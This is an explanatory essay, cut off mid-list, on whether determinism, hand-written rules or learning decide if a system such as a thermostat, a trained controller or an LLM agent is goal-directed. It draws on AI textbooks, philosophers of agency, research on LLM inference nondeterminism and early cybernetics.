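# Does determinism or rule-based design settle whether a system is goal-directed?

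## What determinism, rules, learning and goals mean

A system is goal-directed if it acts so as to bring about some outcome. Researchers in artificial intelligence, control engineering and the philosophy of mind disagree about which machines fit this description. Most would call a chess program that plays for checkmate goal-directed. They are divided over the household thermostat, which reliably brings a room to a chosen temperature but consists of little more than a thermometer and a switch. On a common view, the thermostat has no goals because it merely follows rules, whereas a machine-learning system, which engineers train on data or rewards instead of writing out its responses, may well have some. Many machines are hybrid systems that combine hand-written rules with trained components, so this view affects which parts their overseers think need monitoring.

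### The argument from the complete list

A thermostat might switch the heating on below 19 °C and off above 21 °C, and leave it unchanged in between. Such a thermostat is a threshold controller, a device with hand-written rules that starts or stops an action when a measured quantity crosses a set value. If its thermometer reports tenths of a degree from 0 to 40 °C, there are 401 possible readings, and the heating may already be on or off at each one, so the designer can list everything the device will do in 802 lines. Anyone with the list can predict every switch, and adding that the thermostat's goal is a warm room changes none of the predictions. If the arrangement has a purpose at all, it is the purpose of the person who chose 19 and 21 °C.

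Reputable sources support parts of this argument. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig write in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their standard AI textbook, that someone who specifies an agent's action for every possible history of inputs has said "more or less everything there is to say" about the agent. According to course slides from UMBC, a university in Maryland, a system is not autonomous if it follows decisions its designer made in advance. In *Math for AI Safety* (2026), the mathematician Lionel Levine describes an "old reflex" that software cannot have goals and that the goal belongs only to the human operator. Levine thinks the reflex is right about calculators and compilers, but not about AI agents that carry out tasks on their own.

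If a complete list of a system's responses leaves no room for a goal, then no program has a goal, trained or untrained. Russell and Norvig point out that an experimenter could in principle draw up such a list for any agent by trying every input history. A chess program therefore has one too, though nobody could store it, since they put it at 10<sup>150</sup> entries or more. Anyone who wants to deny that the thermostat has a goal, but leave open whether the trained network has one, needs some further difference between them. The candidates are that the thermostat is deterministic, that people wrote its rules, and that it was not trained.

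### Determinism, explicit rules and learning

A system is deterministic if its present state and its input together fix its next state and its output. It is rule-based if it follows explicit rules that people wrote. A learned system gets its responses from training. Real systems mix these properties freely, although in everyday talk people group determinism with hand-written rules and contrast both with learning.

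If a random number generator made the thermostat flip its switch at one reading in a hundred between 19 and 21 °C, the thermostat would no longer be deterministic, though people would still have written all its rules and it would have learned nothing. Hardly anyone would think the change had given it a goal. Randomness can also improve a simple rule-following system. Russell and Norvig imagine a robot vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares, with a dirt sensor but no way of telling which square it is on. If its rule is to move left whenever its square is clean, it never reaches the right square when it starts on the left. If it chooses its direction by coin toss instead, it reaches the other square in two steps on average.

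A trained neural network can be as predictable as a switch. The network multiplies its inputs by stored numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes them through simple functions, layer by layer. Training adjusts the weights. After engineers freeze them, the same input yields the same scores, so a program that always takes the highest-scoring action will take the same action whenever it gets that input.

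When a learned controller does vary, the cause may lie outside the learned part. In *Go Beyond Black-box Policies*, An, Ding and Du (2024) ran a heating controller ten times through one simulated day with identical weather and occupancy. At one time step, 15 °C and 22 °C each had more than a 10% chance of being chosen. The controller had learned a model that predicts room temperature, but the variation came from the optimiser attached to that model, which uses random search to find a good sequence of actions. To remove the randomness, An and colleagues recorded the setting the controller chose most often in each of many situations and fitted a decision tree to the records. The tree is a branching series of questions, each comparing one input with one threshold, that ends in a temperature setting. It is deterministic and readable, and each step is the kind of comparison a thermostat makes,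 though its content came from a trained system. In their tests, it saved 68.4% more energy than the best existing method.

That tree only approximates the controller behind it, but other conversions are exact. In *BehaVerify*, Serbinowska, Wooding and colleagues (2026) trained two networks to steer a drone around 22 obstacles on a 10 × 10 grid. Each network takes the drone's position and destination as four whole numbers and picks one of four directions or no move. Four numbers with ten possible values each make 10,000 combinations, so the researchers ran each network on all of them and stored its answers as a list. Each list therefore matches its network on every possible input.

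Enumeration works only when the set of inputs is small and finite, but exact rewriting has no such limit. Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023), in *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers*, proved that an equivalent decision tree exists for any network that chooses from a fixed set of actions and uses the common ReLU unit, which passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. Their proof also shows how to build the tree. Whether a given unit passes its number through or outputs zero depends on an inequality in the inputs, and the tree checks these inequalities one after another. Once they are all checked, each action's score is a linear formula in the inputs, and a few more comparisons find the highest score. A theorem in *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) covers every ReLU network in which signals run one way, over all real-valued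 inputs. Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, extended the method to networks with image filters and networks with memory. They concede that the trees may be too complex to understand, since each check involves many inputs at once.

An explicit rule need not be readable, and making it readable can lower performance. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, fitted trees with at most 1,024 end points to trained network controllers on standard control tasks. On a simulated swimming robot, the tree and the network both averaged 355. On a running robot, the tree scored 5,023 and the network 8,898. On one version of a lunar-landing task, the tree beat the network, 233 to 149.

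Conversion also works in the opposite direction. *Editable XAI* (2026) turns a decision tree that a user wrote into an exactly equivalent neural network. We therefore can't tell whether a system was trained or written by hand just from whether it contains a network or rules.

| System | Deterministic? | Stored as explicit rules? | Content from training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat, 19/21 °C | Yes | Yes | No |
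| Thermostat with random flips | No | Yes | No |
| Drone network of Serbinowska and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes |
| The same network as 10,000 cases | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Original heating controller in An and colleagues | No | No | In part |
| User's tree turned into a network, *Editable XAI* | Yes | No | No |

### Two devices with one policy

Suppose a small neural network replaces the thermostat, with the same thermometer's reading and its own last output as inputs. Engineers trained it by trial and error, with a reward that fell when the room strayed from about 20 °C or the boiler switched too often, and then froze its weights. At every temperature the house reaches, it switches the boiler exactly as the thermostat does, so the people living there could not tell which they had.

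The devices share a policy, which is the mapping from what a system observes to what it does, however engineers produce or store it. Russell and Norvig call this the agent function and distinguish it from the agent program, which runs inside the machine. The two devices run different programs but share the same function, though only over the temperatures that occur in the house. What the frozen policy would do at 35 °C is unknown and may matter.

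Both devices work by feedback, meaning that the measured result of one action affects the next. The heating warms the air, and the thermometer then measures the air's temperature. A feedback controller's set-point is the value at which it holds a quantity, here 20 °C, the middle of the band. Choosing a set-point can be another system's action. In the building that An and colleagues simulated, the learned controller chose set-points instead of switching the heating itself.

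A utility function assigns higher numbers to the outcomes that a system is modeled as preferring. The reward in the same study has this form. It deducts points for energy use and, when the building is occupied, for every degree outside a comfort range (20 to 23.5 °C in winter). But a training reward does not automatically become the trained system's utility function. Levine notes that the two often differ, especially when conditions in use differ from those in training.

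### Behavioural and mechanistic accounts of goals

Whether either device has a goal depends on what it means to have a goal. On a behavioural account, it depends on what a system does, or would do, across circumstances. The best-known example is Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which treats a system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires whenever doing so predicts its behaviour well. On a mechanistic account, a system has a goal only if some internal part represents an outcome and guides action towards it. Many mechanistic accounts require internal search, a process that goes through possible actions and picks the best by some standard. The forum post *Literature Review on Goal-Directedness* points out that Dennett counts thermostats as goal-directed although they run no search, and that no definition built on search can fit both kinds of account.

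Behavioural accounts risk counting every system as goal-directed. The AI researcher Rohin Shah argued that any behaviour maximises some utility function, such as one that assigns 1 to exactly what the system does and 0 to everything else. Defenders of these accounts therefore add a condition, usually that the goal be simple or that it predict behaviour better than a description of the mechanism does.

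Under a behavioural account, if two devices have the same policy for every input, either both are goal-directed or neither is. A mechanistic account can distinguish them, but the learned device will not necessarily be the one with the goal, since the trained network may contain only two thresholds. Hand-written programs can also contain all the machinery that a mechanistic account requires. For example, the drone networks of Serbinowska and colleagues replaced A*, a hand-written algorithm that searches for a route to a destination. The trained networks instead map position and destination directly to a move.

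Their experiment also shows a gap in the argument from the complete list. The researchers had a complete list of responses for each network, but they could not tell from the lists alone whether the drone would arrive. They had to check each list together with a model of the grid, because whether a policy brings about an outcome depends on both the policy and its surroundings. With the network that matched its training data perfectly, the drone always reached its destination unless the destination was an obstacle. With the other network, which was 99.95% accurate, the drone could stall, repeating a useless move.

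### Where textbooks put the thermostat

Russell and Norvig define an agent as anything that one can view as perceiving through sensors and acting through actuators. The 2012 lecture slides *Intelligent Agents*, which follow their book, list thermostats as agents alongside humans and robots. An agent by this definition need not have goals. A simple reflex agent responds to its current input using condition-action rules, while a goal-based agent chooses actions by combining information about desirable situations with a model of what its actions do. For example, a reflex taxi brakes because brake lights come on ahead, whereas a goal-based taxi could work out that the car in front will slow down and that it needs to brake to avoid hitting it.

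The 19/21 °C thermostat needs one bit of memory, because at 20 °C its response depends on whether the heating is already on. It is therefore not quite a simple reflex agent and is closer to the textbook's class of reflex agents with internal state, but it is still a reflex agent. The network is one too, if all it does is map readings to switch positions. The classification doesn't depend on whether the rules were learned or built in. Russell and Norvig remark that people learn some condition-action links, as in driving, and are born with others, such as blinking.

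One of their criteria is flexibility. They praise goal-based agents because a user can redirect one by naming a new destination, whereas someone has to replace a reflex agent's rules. If the thermostat has a dial that shifts both thresholds, a user can redirect it at once by turning the dial to 23 °C. The frozen network has no dial, so engineers would have to retrain it. By this criterion, the hand-written thermostat is oddly more goal-based than the learned network, although it still has no model of what heating does.

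David Poole and Alan Mackworth are more generous in *Agents Situated in Environments*, a section of their AI textbook. They describe the thermostat as an agent with preferences embedded in it, such as keeping the room pleasant, even though it "arguably does not know" that these are its preferences. They write that an agent's preferences are often its designer's, and that instilling them is the reason to design an agent. On this account, a device can have a preference even if the preference came from its designer. But Poole and Mackworth also say that whether an agent is purposive is "a modeling assumption". A drug-sniffing dog may be purposive for one application, while for another a dog is just part of the environment. The two textbooks agree about how a thermostat works but differ over which facts about it justify the word.

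### Evidence that could decide the matter

Measurement cannot settle a disagreement about what words mean. Philosophical argument can test whether the meaning of "goal" excludes deterministic systems, and whether people who say it does apply the same standard to humans. Mathematical proof can show when a set of rules and a maximiser of some utility function are the same policy, in which case observing their behaviour can never distinguish them. With a formal definition of agency, we can classify each device definitively, but the classification is only as good as the definition.

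Experiments bear most directly on behavioural accounts. An experimenter can change what an action leads to, for instance by connecting the thermostat's output to an air conditioner, and watch whether the behaviour changes to preserve the original outcome. For mechanistic accounts, researchers have to look inside the network for a part that represents an outcome, alter it and see whether the actions change accordingly. A clear success is strong evidence, but a failure is weaker evidence because the researchers may have looked in the wrong place. The record of deployed hybrid systems can show whether problems start in the written rules, the learned parts or the connection between them. Statutes and court rulings cannot establish that a thermostat has a goal, but they do show whether people who must assign responsibility find the line between rules and learning worth drawing.

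## Philosophical arguments about determinism and agency

Some people deny that a thermostat has a goal because it is deterministic and so could not have done anything else. Philosophers have long debated the same inference about human beings, but mostly in relation to agency and free will, which are easy to confuse with goal-directedness. An agent can act, whereas a stone only moves when something pushes it. A being with free will can also choose between alternatives and control what it does, which many philosophers regard as a condition of moral responsibility. A spider hunting a fly is goal-directed and probably an agent, but hardly anyone holds it morally responsible for killing the fly.

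In this debate, determinism usually means that the facts about the whole universe at one moment, together with the laws of nature, entail everything that happens afterwards. A machine can be deterministic even if the universe is not. For example, chance may affect the weather outside a house, but the thermostat will still respond the same way whenever it gets the same reading.

### Steward's argument that agents settle what happens

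Helen Steward (2012) argues in *The Metaphysical Presuppositions of Moral Responsibility* that nothing could act in a deterministic universe. Her argument applies to animals such as cats as well as to people. It does not depend on fairness, whereas most philosophers who think determinism threatens responsibility argue that it seems unfair to blame people for what they could not avoid.

She says that when an agent acts, it settles something at that moment, such as whether its arm goes up. Nobody can settle a matter that something else has already settled. If determinism is true, the distant past and the laws of nature settled every matter long before there were any agents. Nothing would then remain for an agent to settle, so there would be no agents.

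For Steward, a movement is an action only if the agent had the power, at that moment, not to move in exactly that way. The agent need not have been able to refrain altogether. A bored cat that spots a mouse may be unable to stop itself from stalking it, but it could still have taken another route through the grass or waited a little longer before pouncing.

The main rival to Steward's view is the Causal Theory of Action. On this theory, someone who raises an arm has acted if their beliefs and desires caused the arm to rise in the right way. Determinism then poses no threat to agency, because beliefs and desires can cause movements in a deterministic universe. Steward replies that nobody has specified "the right way" without circularity or counterexamples. The theory also fits badly with actions that have no obvious mental cause, such as fidgeting or pacing absent-mindedly. And she thinks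 it leaves out the agent. As people ordinarily understand action, even the firmest decision does not produce a movement by itself, because the agent still has to carry it out and might not.

Steward does not count machines as agents. When a computer opens a program, she writes, events among its parts seem to explain everything that happens. She doubts that we have a coherent idea of an agent that is not an animal. Her view therefore excludes both the trained network and the thermostat. Making either of them random would not make it an agent, because she treats indeterminism as necessary for agency but not sufficient. Whether they could still have goals depends on what a goal is. Steward thinks that a desire needs a subject. But someone who defines a goal simply as an outcome that a system reliably steers towards could accept her whole argument and still say that a thermostat has one.

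### Objections from Clarke and Beebee

Randolph Clarke, in *Agency and Incompatibilism*, objects that "settle" has more than one meaning. Suppose he reads about the Kennedy assassination, talks to experts and finally makes up his mind about whether Oswald acted alone. At that moment he settles what he believes. If determinism is true, conditions at the beginning of the universe had already settled the matter in a different sense, by making it inevitable that he would reach this belief. Clarke sees no contradiction in saying both. Steward's conclusion follows only if agency involves the kind of settling that needs an open future, and Clarke finds no argument that it does.

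In her *Replies to Randolph Clarke, John Bishop and Helen Beebee*, Steward (2014) concedes that she tried to pin down the stronger meaning with a phrase that is just as ambiguous, namely that agents settle matters at a particular time. But she maintains that she does have an argument. She says it is an empirical question what our concept of agency contains, and she points to intuitions and to developmental psychology, which suggests that even three-month-old infants treat animate things differently from other objects.

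That evidence supports only part of what Steward needs to show. An infant may expect a cat to move by itself without having any view about whether the past already determined its route. The psychologist Shaun Nichols has tested the more relevant question of whether people think of agents, but not objects, as able to do otherwise, but Steward finds fault with his work. Even if everyone's concept of agency did include an open future, the concept could be mistaken about cats. Steward accepts that possibility, but argues that the concept probably evolved because it tracks a real difference between animals and inanimate things. That difference could be one of organisation, which determinism does not rule out.

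Steward also has to explain how a whole animal can influence its own neurons, and she does this by appealing to coordination. To type a paragraph, a person has to stay upright, watch the screen, think of what to say and move eight fingers in the right order. She argues that citing the earlier state of every neuron would explain one enormous coincidence with another. To explain why these activities happen together, we have to look at the whole animal, which organises its parts to serve its purposes.

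Helen Beebee (2014), in *Radical indeterminism and top-down causation*, does not see why top-down causation requires a gap in the laws that govern the neurons. A whirlpool may explain the movements of its water molecules even if each state of the molecules necessitates the next. Steward agrees about whirlpools but replies that only agency needs indeterminism, because only agents settle what happens. Her reply brings back Clarke's question about which kind of settling agency involves.

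Beebee also uses the term "pseudo-determinism" for a universe in which the past and the laws fix the probability of each outcome. Most philosophers would call such a universe indeterministic. Steward's view excludes it as well, since she holds that the laws do not fix even the probability that an agent will act in a certain way. Beebee points out that the idea of settling cannot justify this extra requirement, because an event with a probability of one half remains open until it happens.

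Steward says that if physicists ever proved determinism beyond doubt, she would withdraw the claim that agency is essentially indeterministic rather than conclude that there are no agents. So she is more confident that cats and people act than that acting requires indeterminism.

### Covrigaru and Lindsay on what a chess computer lacks

In *Deterministic Autonomous Systems*, Covrigaru and Lindsay (1991) asked why people see a dog as autonomous but not a chess computer, even though the computer is far better at a hard intellectual task. They started from what they call the standard scientific view, that both are mechanisms and in principle deterministic. On that view, determinism cannot distinguish them. Unpredictability cannot distinguish them either, because chaotic systems are unpredictable even though they obey deterministic laws.

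Covrigaru and Lindsay accept that the chess computer has a goal, winning, but they don't think this goal makes it autonomous. In their view, an autonomous system needs several top-level goals, meaning goals that aren't just steps towards another goal, and must be able to select among them. A chess program can generate any number of subgoals, but it can only play chess. Some of an autonomous system's goals should also be homeostatic, meaning that the system has to maintain some condition. Always having clean dishes in the cupboard is a homeostatic goal, whereas washing the dishes in the sink is an achievable one, because it ends when the dishes are clean.

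On one view, where a goal comes from doesn't matter. Any goal that a deterministic system acquires must come from outside or be a subgoal of one it already has, so no goal is new in a deeper sense. Goals that a designer builds into a system count as the system's own. This view conflicts with the claim that a thermostat's purpose can only be the purpose of whoever chose its settings of 19 and 21 °C.

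The thermostat meets one of these standards better than the chess computer does, because keeping a room near 20 °C is a homeostatic goal. But it has only that goal, so it has none to choose between. A controller that also kept the house free of damp, and used a fixed rule to decide which problem to deal with first, would have two. It would still fall short on most of the ten marks of autonomy that Covrigaru and Lindsay list, such as robustness in changing surroundings, selective attention and a variety of complex responses, but none of the ten requires randomness or prior training.

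They did not survey anyone about dogs or chess computers, and they describe autonomy as "in the eye of the beholder". Their argument shows at most that a deterministic machine could have every feature that leads people to call something autonomous. Steward could accept this and still deny that the machine acts.

### List's argument from levels of description

In *Can AI systems have free will?* (*Synthese*, 2025), Christian List sets three conditions for free will. The system must be an intentional agent, which acts in a goal-directed way on the basis of beliefs and desires. It must have alternative possibilities, and its beliefs and desires must make the difference to what it does. A system could therefore meet the first condition, and so be goal-directed, without having free will.

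List cites a survey in which almost 60% of professional philosophers said that free will is compatible with determinism. Some of them think that free will does not require alternatives, but List thinks it does, so he has to explain how a system that runs on deterministic algorithms could have them. He argues that what is possible depends on the level at which we describe the system.

A system can have a true description that is deterministic and a coarser one, also true, that is not. For example, suppose a system has four exact states, or microstates, called a1, a2, b and c. State a1 always leads to b, and a2 always leads to c. An observer who can tell b from c but not a1 from a2 sees a1 and a2 as a single coarse state, A = {a1, a2}. Given a1, the next state must be b, but given only A, it could be b or c.

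A system can also be indeterministic at the fine level and deterministic at the coarse one. If a1 and a2 each led to b or c by chance, and the observer could not tell b from c either, A would lead with certainty to the coarse state B = {b, c}. A system is therefore deterministic or indeterministic only relative to a level of description. In List's view, the relevant level for choice is the one at which we talk about beliefs, desires and options. Many microstates of a brain or computer could underlie the same beliefs and desires, and some of them may lead to different actions.

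However, having several possible outcomes under a coarse description is not enough for choice, because such descriptions are easy to find. The exact speed and spin of a tossed coin may fix how it lands, but the description "someone has tossed the coin" leaves heads and tails open, and nobody thinks the coin chooses. The same applies to the 19/21 °C thermostat. At 20 °C it keeps the heating as it was, so an observer who sees only the temperature finds two possible outputs. Once the observer checks whether the boiler is already on, only one output is possible.

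List also requires that viewing the system as a choice-making agent be "explanatorily clearly superior" to not doing so. This test draws on Dennett's intentional stance, but List treats a successful explanation as evidence that agency is real, not as what makes something an agent. People pass the test easily. Nobody can explain an election by tracing the voters' neurons, but we can explain it by citing the available parties and what the voters wanted.

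A thermostat fails the test. We can say that it "believes" the room is too cold and "chooses" to switch on the heating, but a mechanical description explains its behaviour equally well and is arguably simpler. List says much the same of a simple chess computer. We can describe it as comparing the legal moves and choosing the one that scores highest on its objective function, but we can also describe it as a rule that takes each board position to the next, without mentioning options or choice. Ascribing free will to either device would credit it with richer capacities than it plausibly has.

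The chess example is weaker than the thermostat example. Nobody could store the complete table of moves, so in practice the rule has to refer to the objective function. List admits in a footnote that one might then argue that the description still relies on the language of choice. He also says that a system may qualify as an agent if it is so complex that explaining it in non-agential terms is not feasible in practice. The test therefore depends on the system's complexity and how it can be explained, not on how it got its policy. A network that had learned only two thresholds would fail the test, as the thermostat does, while an elaborate hand-written planner might pass.

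Steward would not accept the test as a substitute for an open future. Her 2014 replies discuss earlier work by List and Peter Menzies on how mental states make a difference to actions. She says that a woman's wish for bread may be causally relevant to her trip to the shops, but a stone's mass is also causally relevant to whether it breaks a window, and the stone is not an agent. List can reply that the stone fails his other conditions, since we gain nothing by explaining its path in terms of beliefs and options. He and Steward still disagree about whether a system that met all his conditions would need anything more to be an agent.

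List rejects the view, held by some writers, that free will requires unpredictability. An agent can be predictable because it has stable reasons. List dislikes alcohol, for example, so his friends can predict that he will order a soft drink at a restaurant, but he still makes a choice when he orders.

### How deterministic are language models?

Language models such as the one behind ChatGPT seem non-deterministic because they often give different answers to the same question. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) explain in *The Token Not Taken* where the variation comes from. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a score, the software turns the scores into probabilities, and the decoder picks a token. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is, and at temperature zero the decoder always picks the most probable token.

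At temperatures above zero, the decoder usually relies on a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm whose output looks random but follows entirely from its starting state, or seed. Hydari and Iqbal point out that the generated text is a deterministic function of the seed, the model, the input, the decoder and the numerical details of the computation. A user who sees only the question is in the same position as the observer who sees only the coarse state A.

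In *Moral Agency in Silico*, Porter (2024) set a language model's temperature to zero to make it deterministic, then argued from its answers to moral dilemmas that such a system can show a form of free will. But temperature zero does not guarantee identical answers. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, explained why in a September 2025 blog post, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*.

Computers round off the results of arithmetic, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. For example, (0.1 + 10<sup>20</sup>) − 10<sup>20</sup> comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10<sup>20</sup> − 10<sup>20</sup>) comes out as 0.1. When the lab added the same eight numbers in many random orders, it got 102 different totals. Servers that run language models process several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of addition. One user's answer can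 therefore change with how busy the server is. Many engineers had assumed that the answers vary because parallel processors finish their work in an unpredictable order. According to the lab, the computation that produces a model's answer avoids operations that depend on that order, and a server that receives exactly the same set of requests gives exactly the same outputs.

The lab rewrote the relevant operations so that batch size no longer affects their results. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), 1,000 repeated runs then gave identical outputs. A post on OpenAI's developer forum, also titled *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, reports 80 different answers before the change and one after it.

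This kind of determinism slows language models down. *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (LMSYS, 2025) reports that SGLang, a program for running language models, reduced the average slowdown from the lab's 61.5% to 34.35%. SGLang also lets users set a seed for each request, which makes answers repeatable at temperatures above zero. In *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needed a deterministic answer cut the throughput of its whole batch by 56%, which may be why engineers mostly used the method for debugging and verification. Later that year, *CoRun* described a way to control how the server groups its work, which gave deterministic outputs with 15–324% more throughput than the batch-independent approach.

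Variation has causes other than batching. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) examines the effect of a server reusing stored computations from earlier prompts, with each request sent alone to rule out batching. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that numerical noise hardly affects tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 but significantly affects those between 0.2 and 0.8.

Porter's model may therefore have been less deterministic than the argument assumed. Repeating the experiment with batch-independent software would fix this, but it would not make the model's answers better or worse evidence of moral reasoning.

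### Switching randomness on and off

A hypothetical AI agent has to get a traveller to London by noon. It runs on a language model with a changing random seed. It looks up trains, and when one is cancelled it books another. An engineer then fixes the seed and installs software that keeps the model's output from depending on how requests are batched. The agent's weights are unchanged, and it still rebooks when a train is cancelled. The only difference is that the agent would now make the same booking both times if exactly the same situation came up twice. It would be strange to say that these changes took away the agent's goal.

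On a mechanistic account, the engineer's change doesn't affect whether the agent has a goal, as long as the same parts still represent the destination and guide the bookings. On a behavioural account, randomness can matter only by changing what the agent does. At a very high temperature, the model would pick tokens almost evenly from its whole vocabulary, and the trip would not get booked. A little randomness can help, as it does for the robot vacuum cleaner that cannot tell which square it is on. One formal measure of goal-directedness assigns lower values to more random policies, which is the opposite of what we would expect if determinism ruled out goals.

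Steward could object that a pseudo-random generator never leaves anything open. If the engineer replaced it with a device that picks each token according to when a radioactive atom decays, the next token would be open until the atom decayed. But as Clarke notes, Steward already allows that an atom's decay can settle matters without being anyone's action. The atom would settle which train the traveller takes, and the laws of physics would still fix the probability of each booking, which is the pseudo-determinism that her view also excludes. Even on Steward's theory, then, adding randomness would not make the machine an agent, and removing it would not take away any agency.

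## Feedback control as an account of goals

Adding or removing randomness does not change whether a system, such as a thermostat or a travel-booking agent, has a goal. Whether it has one may depend on how it responds to the results of its own actions. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) proposed that an animal or machine pursues a goal when its remaining distance from the goal guides its actions. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the essay grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The essay became a founding text of cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things.

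### Steering by error

Rosenblueth and colleagues looked only at how an object's outputs relate to its inputs, not at its internal structure, so they could classify animals and machines by the same four divisions.

| Division | What separates the two kinds | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Active or passive | Whether the object supplies the energy for its output | A homing torpedo; a thrown object |
| Purposeful or random | Whether one can interpret the behaviour as directed to a final condition | A homing torpedo; a roulette wheel |
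| With or without feedback | Whether signals from the goal alter the behaviour on the way | A light-following machine; a snake's strike |
| Predictive or not | Whether the object extrapolates the goal's path | A cat chasing a mouse; an amoeba |

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) rejects the view that all machines are purposeful. A clock is designed for a purpose, but its movement is not directed toward any final condition. A gun can serve a purpose, but someone can also fire it at random. The paper calls a homing torpedo intrinsically purposeful because seeking a target is part of how it works.

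They meant negative feedback, in which the object's current distance from the goal controls its behaviour so as to reduce that distance. They called such purposeful behaviour teleological, an old term for whatever people explain by its purpose. Many thinkers had considered teleology opposed to determinism, because a goal lies in the future and a future state cannot cause a present movement. The torpedo avoids this problem because it turns in response to a signal it is receiving now. Rosenblueth and colleagues wrote that teleology in this restricted sense "is not opposed to determinism, but to non-teleology".

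They were less clear about whether every purpose needs feedback. They said all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require it, yet they listed the snake's strike at a frog, which is too fast to correct, as purposeful behaviour without it. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, suggests they used the word in two ways. A signal from the frog starts the strike, but no further signals adjust it.

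The theory also led to a medical hypothesis that physiologists could investigate. If a light-following machine overshoots each time it corrects its course, its swings can grow until it misses the light. Similarly, when patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain, bring a glass of water to their mouth, their hand swings more and more widely and the water spills. Rosenblueth and colleagues suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback in purposeful movement.

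### A timer and a thermostat

Two heaters in a model house show what feedback adds. At each time step, the house loses a tenth of the difference between its temperature T and the temperature outside, and the heating adds 3 °C if it is on:

next T = T + 0.1 × (outside − T) + 3u

Here u is 1 when the heating is on and 0 when it is off. In the long run, the heat coming in balances the heat leaking out, so the average indoor temperature equals the outdoor temperature plus 30 °C times the share of steps with the heating on.

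A timer runs the first heater at every second step. The house averages 5 + 30 × ½ = 20 °C when it is 5 °C outside, but only 10 °C when it is −5 °C outside.

The second is the 19/21 °C thermostat. At 5 °C outside, it settles into a cycle of two steps on and two steps off, so it also runs half the time and keeps the house at an average of 20 °C. At −5 °C outside, it settles into five steps on and one off, so it runs five-sixths of the time and the average is −5 + 30 × ⅚ = 20 °C.

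Both heaters are deterministic, people wrote the rules for both, and neither has learned anything. They differ only in whether the temperature of the house affects what the heater does next.

A third heater could hold the average at 20 °C without this feedback by measuring the outside temperature and running for (20 − outside)/30 of the time, which is one half at 5 °C and five-sixths at −5 °C. But if someone leaves a window open, the house might lose 0.15 of the difference at each step instead of 0.1. At 5 °C outside, the third heater would still run half the time, and the average would fall to 15 °C. The thermostat would switch to three steps on and one off, bringing the average back to 20 °C. It does this without any information about the window. However, by the internal model principle, a theorem of control theory, a controller that cancels such disturbances exactly must contain a model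 of them.

The third heater resembles the striking snake, since its designer worked out the right response in advance. The thermostat also copes with some problems its designer never considered, so on a behavioural account it has a better claim to having a goal than the other two, even though all three follow written rules.

### Goals that are never reached

In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, the philosopher Richard Taylor (1950) thought the 1943 definitions were too loose. Rosenblueth and colleagues counted any change of an object relative to its surroundings as behaviour, so a motionless object "behaves" whenever other things move around it. They defined a goal as a final condition in which the object reaches a "definite correlation" with another object or event, but they didn't define "correlation", which Taylor took to mean any mutual relationship. He also doubted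 that anyone could identify the goal of a lifeless object without tacitly bringing in human purposes.

The idea of a final condition also causes a problem when that condition cannot be reached. Someone may spend an hour looking for a key that a neighbour has melted down. The search clearly has a purpose, even though the key is gone and so cannot send back signals or be found. Taylor himself held that purpose requires a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it, either of which may be unconscious. His view explains the search, because people can want things that no longer exist. It also implies that a thermostat does not act with a purpose unless it has beliefs and desires.

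Defenders of the feedback account can deal with some failures by treating the goal as a value instead of an object. If the boiler breaks, the house never reaches 20 °C, but the thermostat still has a set-point and still responds to the difference between that and the room temperature. But the set-point is a fact about the inside of the device, so this answer gives up part of the original method. To keep to behaviour alone, defenders would have to say what the device would do if the boiler worked. Neither answer explains the search for the key unless the searcher also has something like a representation of the key.

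In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener complained that Taylor objected to almost everything in their earlier paper, but they continued to defend a behavioural test of purpose. *The Things We Do*, a book on feedback and behaviour, quotes their example of a car that chases a man, steered by either a person or mechanical controls. If the car follows him in the same way in both cases, a behavioural test must give the same answer for both. According to Nahas, Rosenblueth and Wiener also revised their classification to allow for passive purposeful behaviour, such as the movement of a compass needle.

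Nahas describes another objection about failure, from the philosopher Hans Jonas. A patient whose hand shakes on the way to a glass of water has failed at something, because the patient wants to drink. A machine with badly adjusted feedback makes the same movements, but Jonas thought the feedback account doesn't explain why they would count as failure. He would not have accepted the reply that the machine fails relative to its set-point, since missing the set-point makes no difference to the machine.

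### Marbles and pendulums

A compass needle swings back to north whichever way someone pushes it. A marble rolls back to the bottom of a bowl, but hardly anyone thinks the marble has a goal. Later philosophers tried to explain how such cases differ from a hunting woodpecker or a guided missile.

The best-known tests are persistence and plasticity. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, takes his definitions from the philosopher Ernest Nagel. Behaviour is plastic with respect to a goal if the system can reach the goal by different paths or from different starting points. It is persistent if the system adjusts, within limits, when something threatens to stop it from reaching the goal. Gerd Sommerhoff's *Analytical Biology* (1950) had already taken a similar approach, requiring a system's responses to suit a range of possible disturbances, not just those that occur. For example, the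 kidneys and muscles of a mammal keep its blood at about 90% water. After the animal drinks or sweats, the kidneys change how fast they remove water and the muscles change how fast they release it.

The marble passes both tests. It reaches the bottom from any side of the bowl, and it returns after a push. Nagel admitted that if every such system counted, almost every process would be goal-directed and the term would be useless. He therefore added that the variables governing the system must be independent of one another, and Bedau examines several versions of this condition:

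- If the system needs two independent variables, the marble fails, but a pendulum on a rubber band passes. Gravity is one variable, and the other is the temperature of the air, which changes the band's length.
- If it needs two independent restoring forces, a steel pendulum swinging above a magnet passes, because gravity and magnetism both pull it back.
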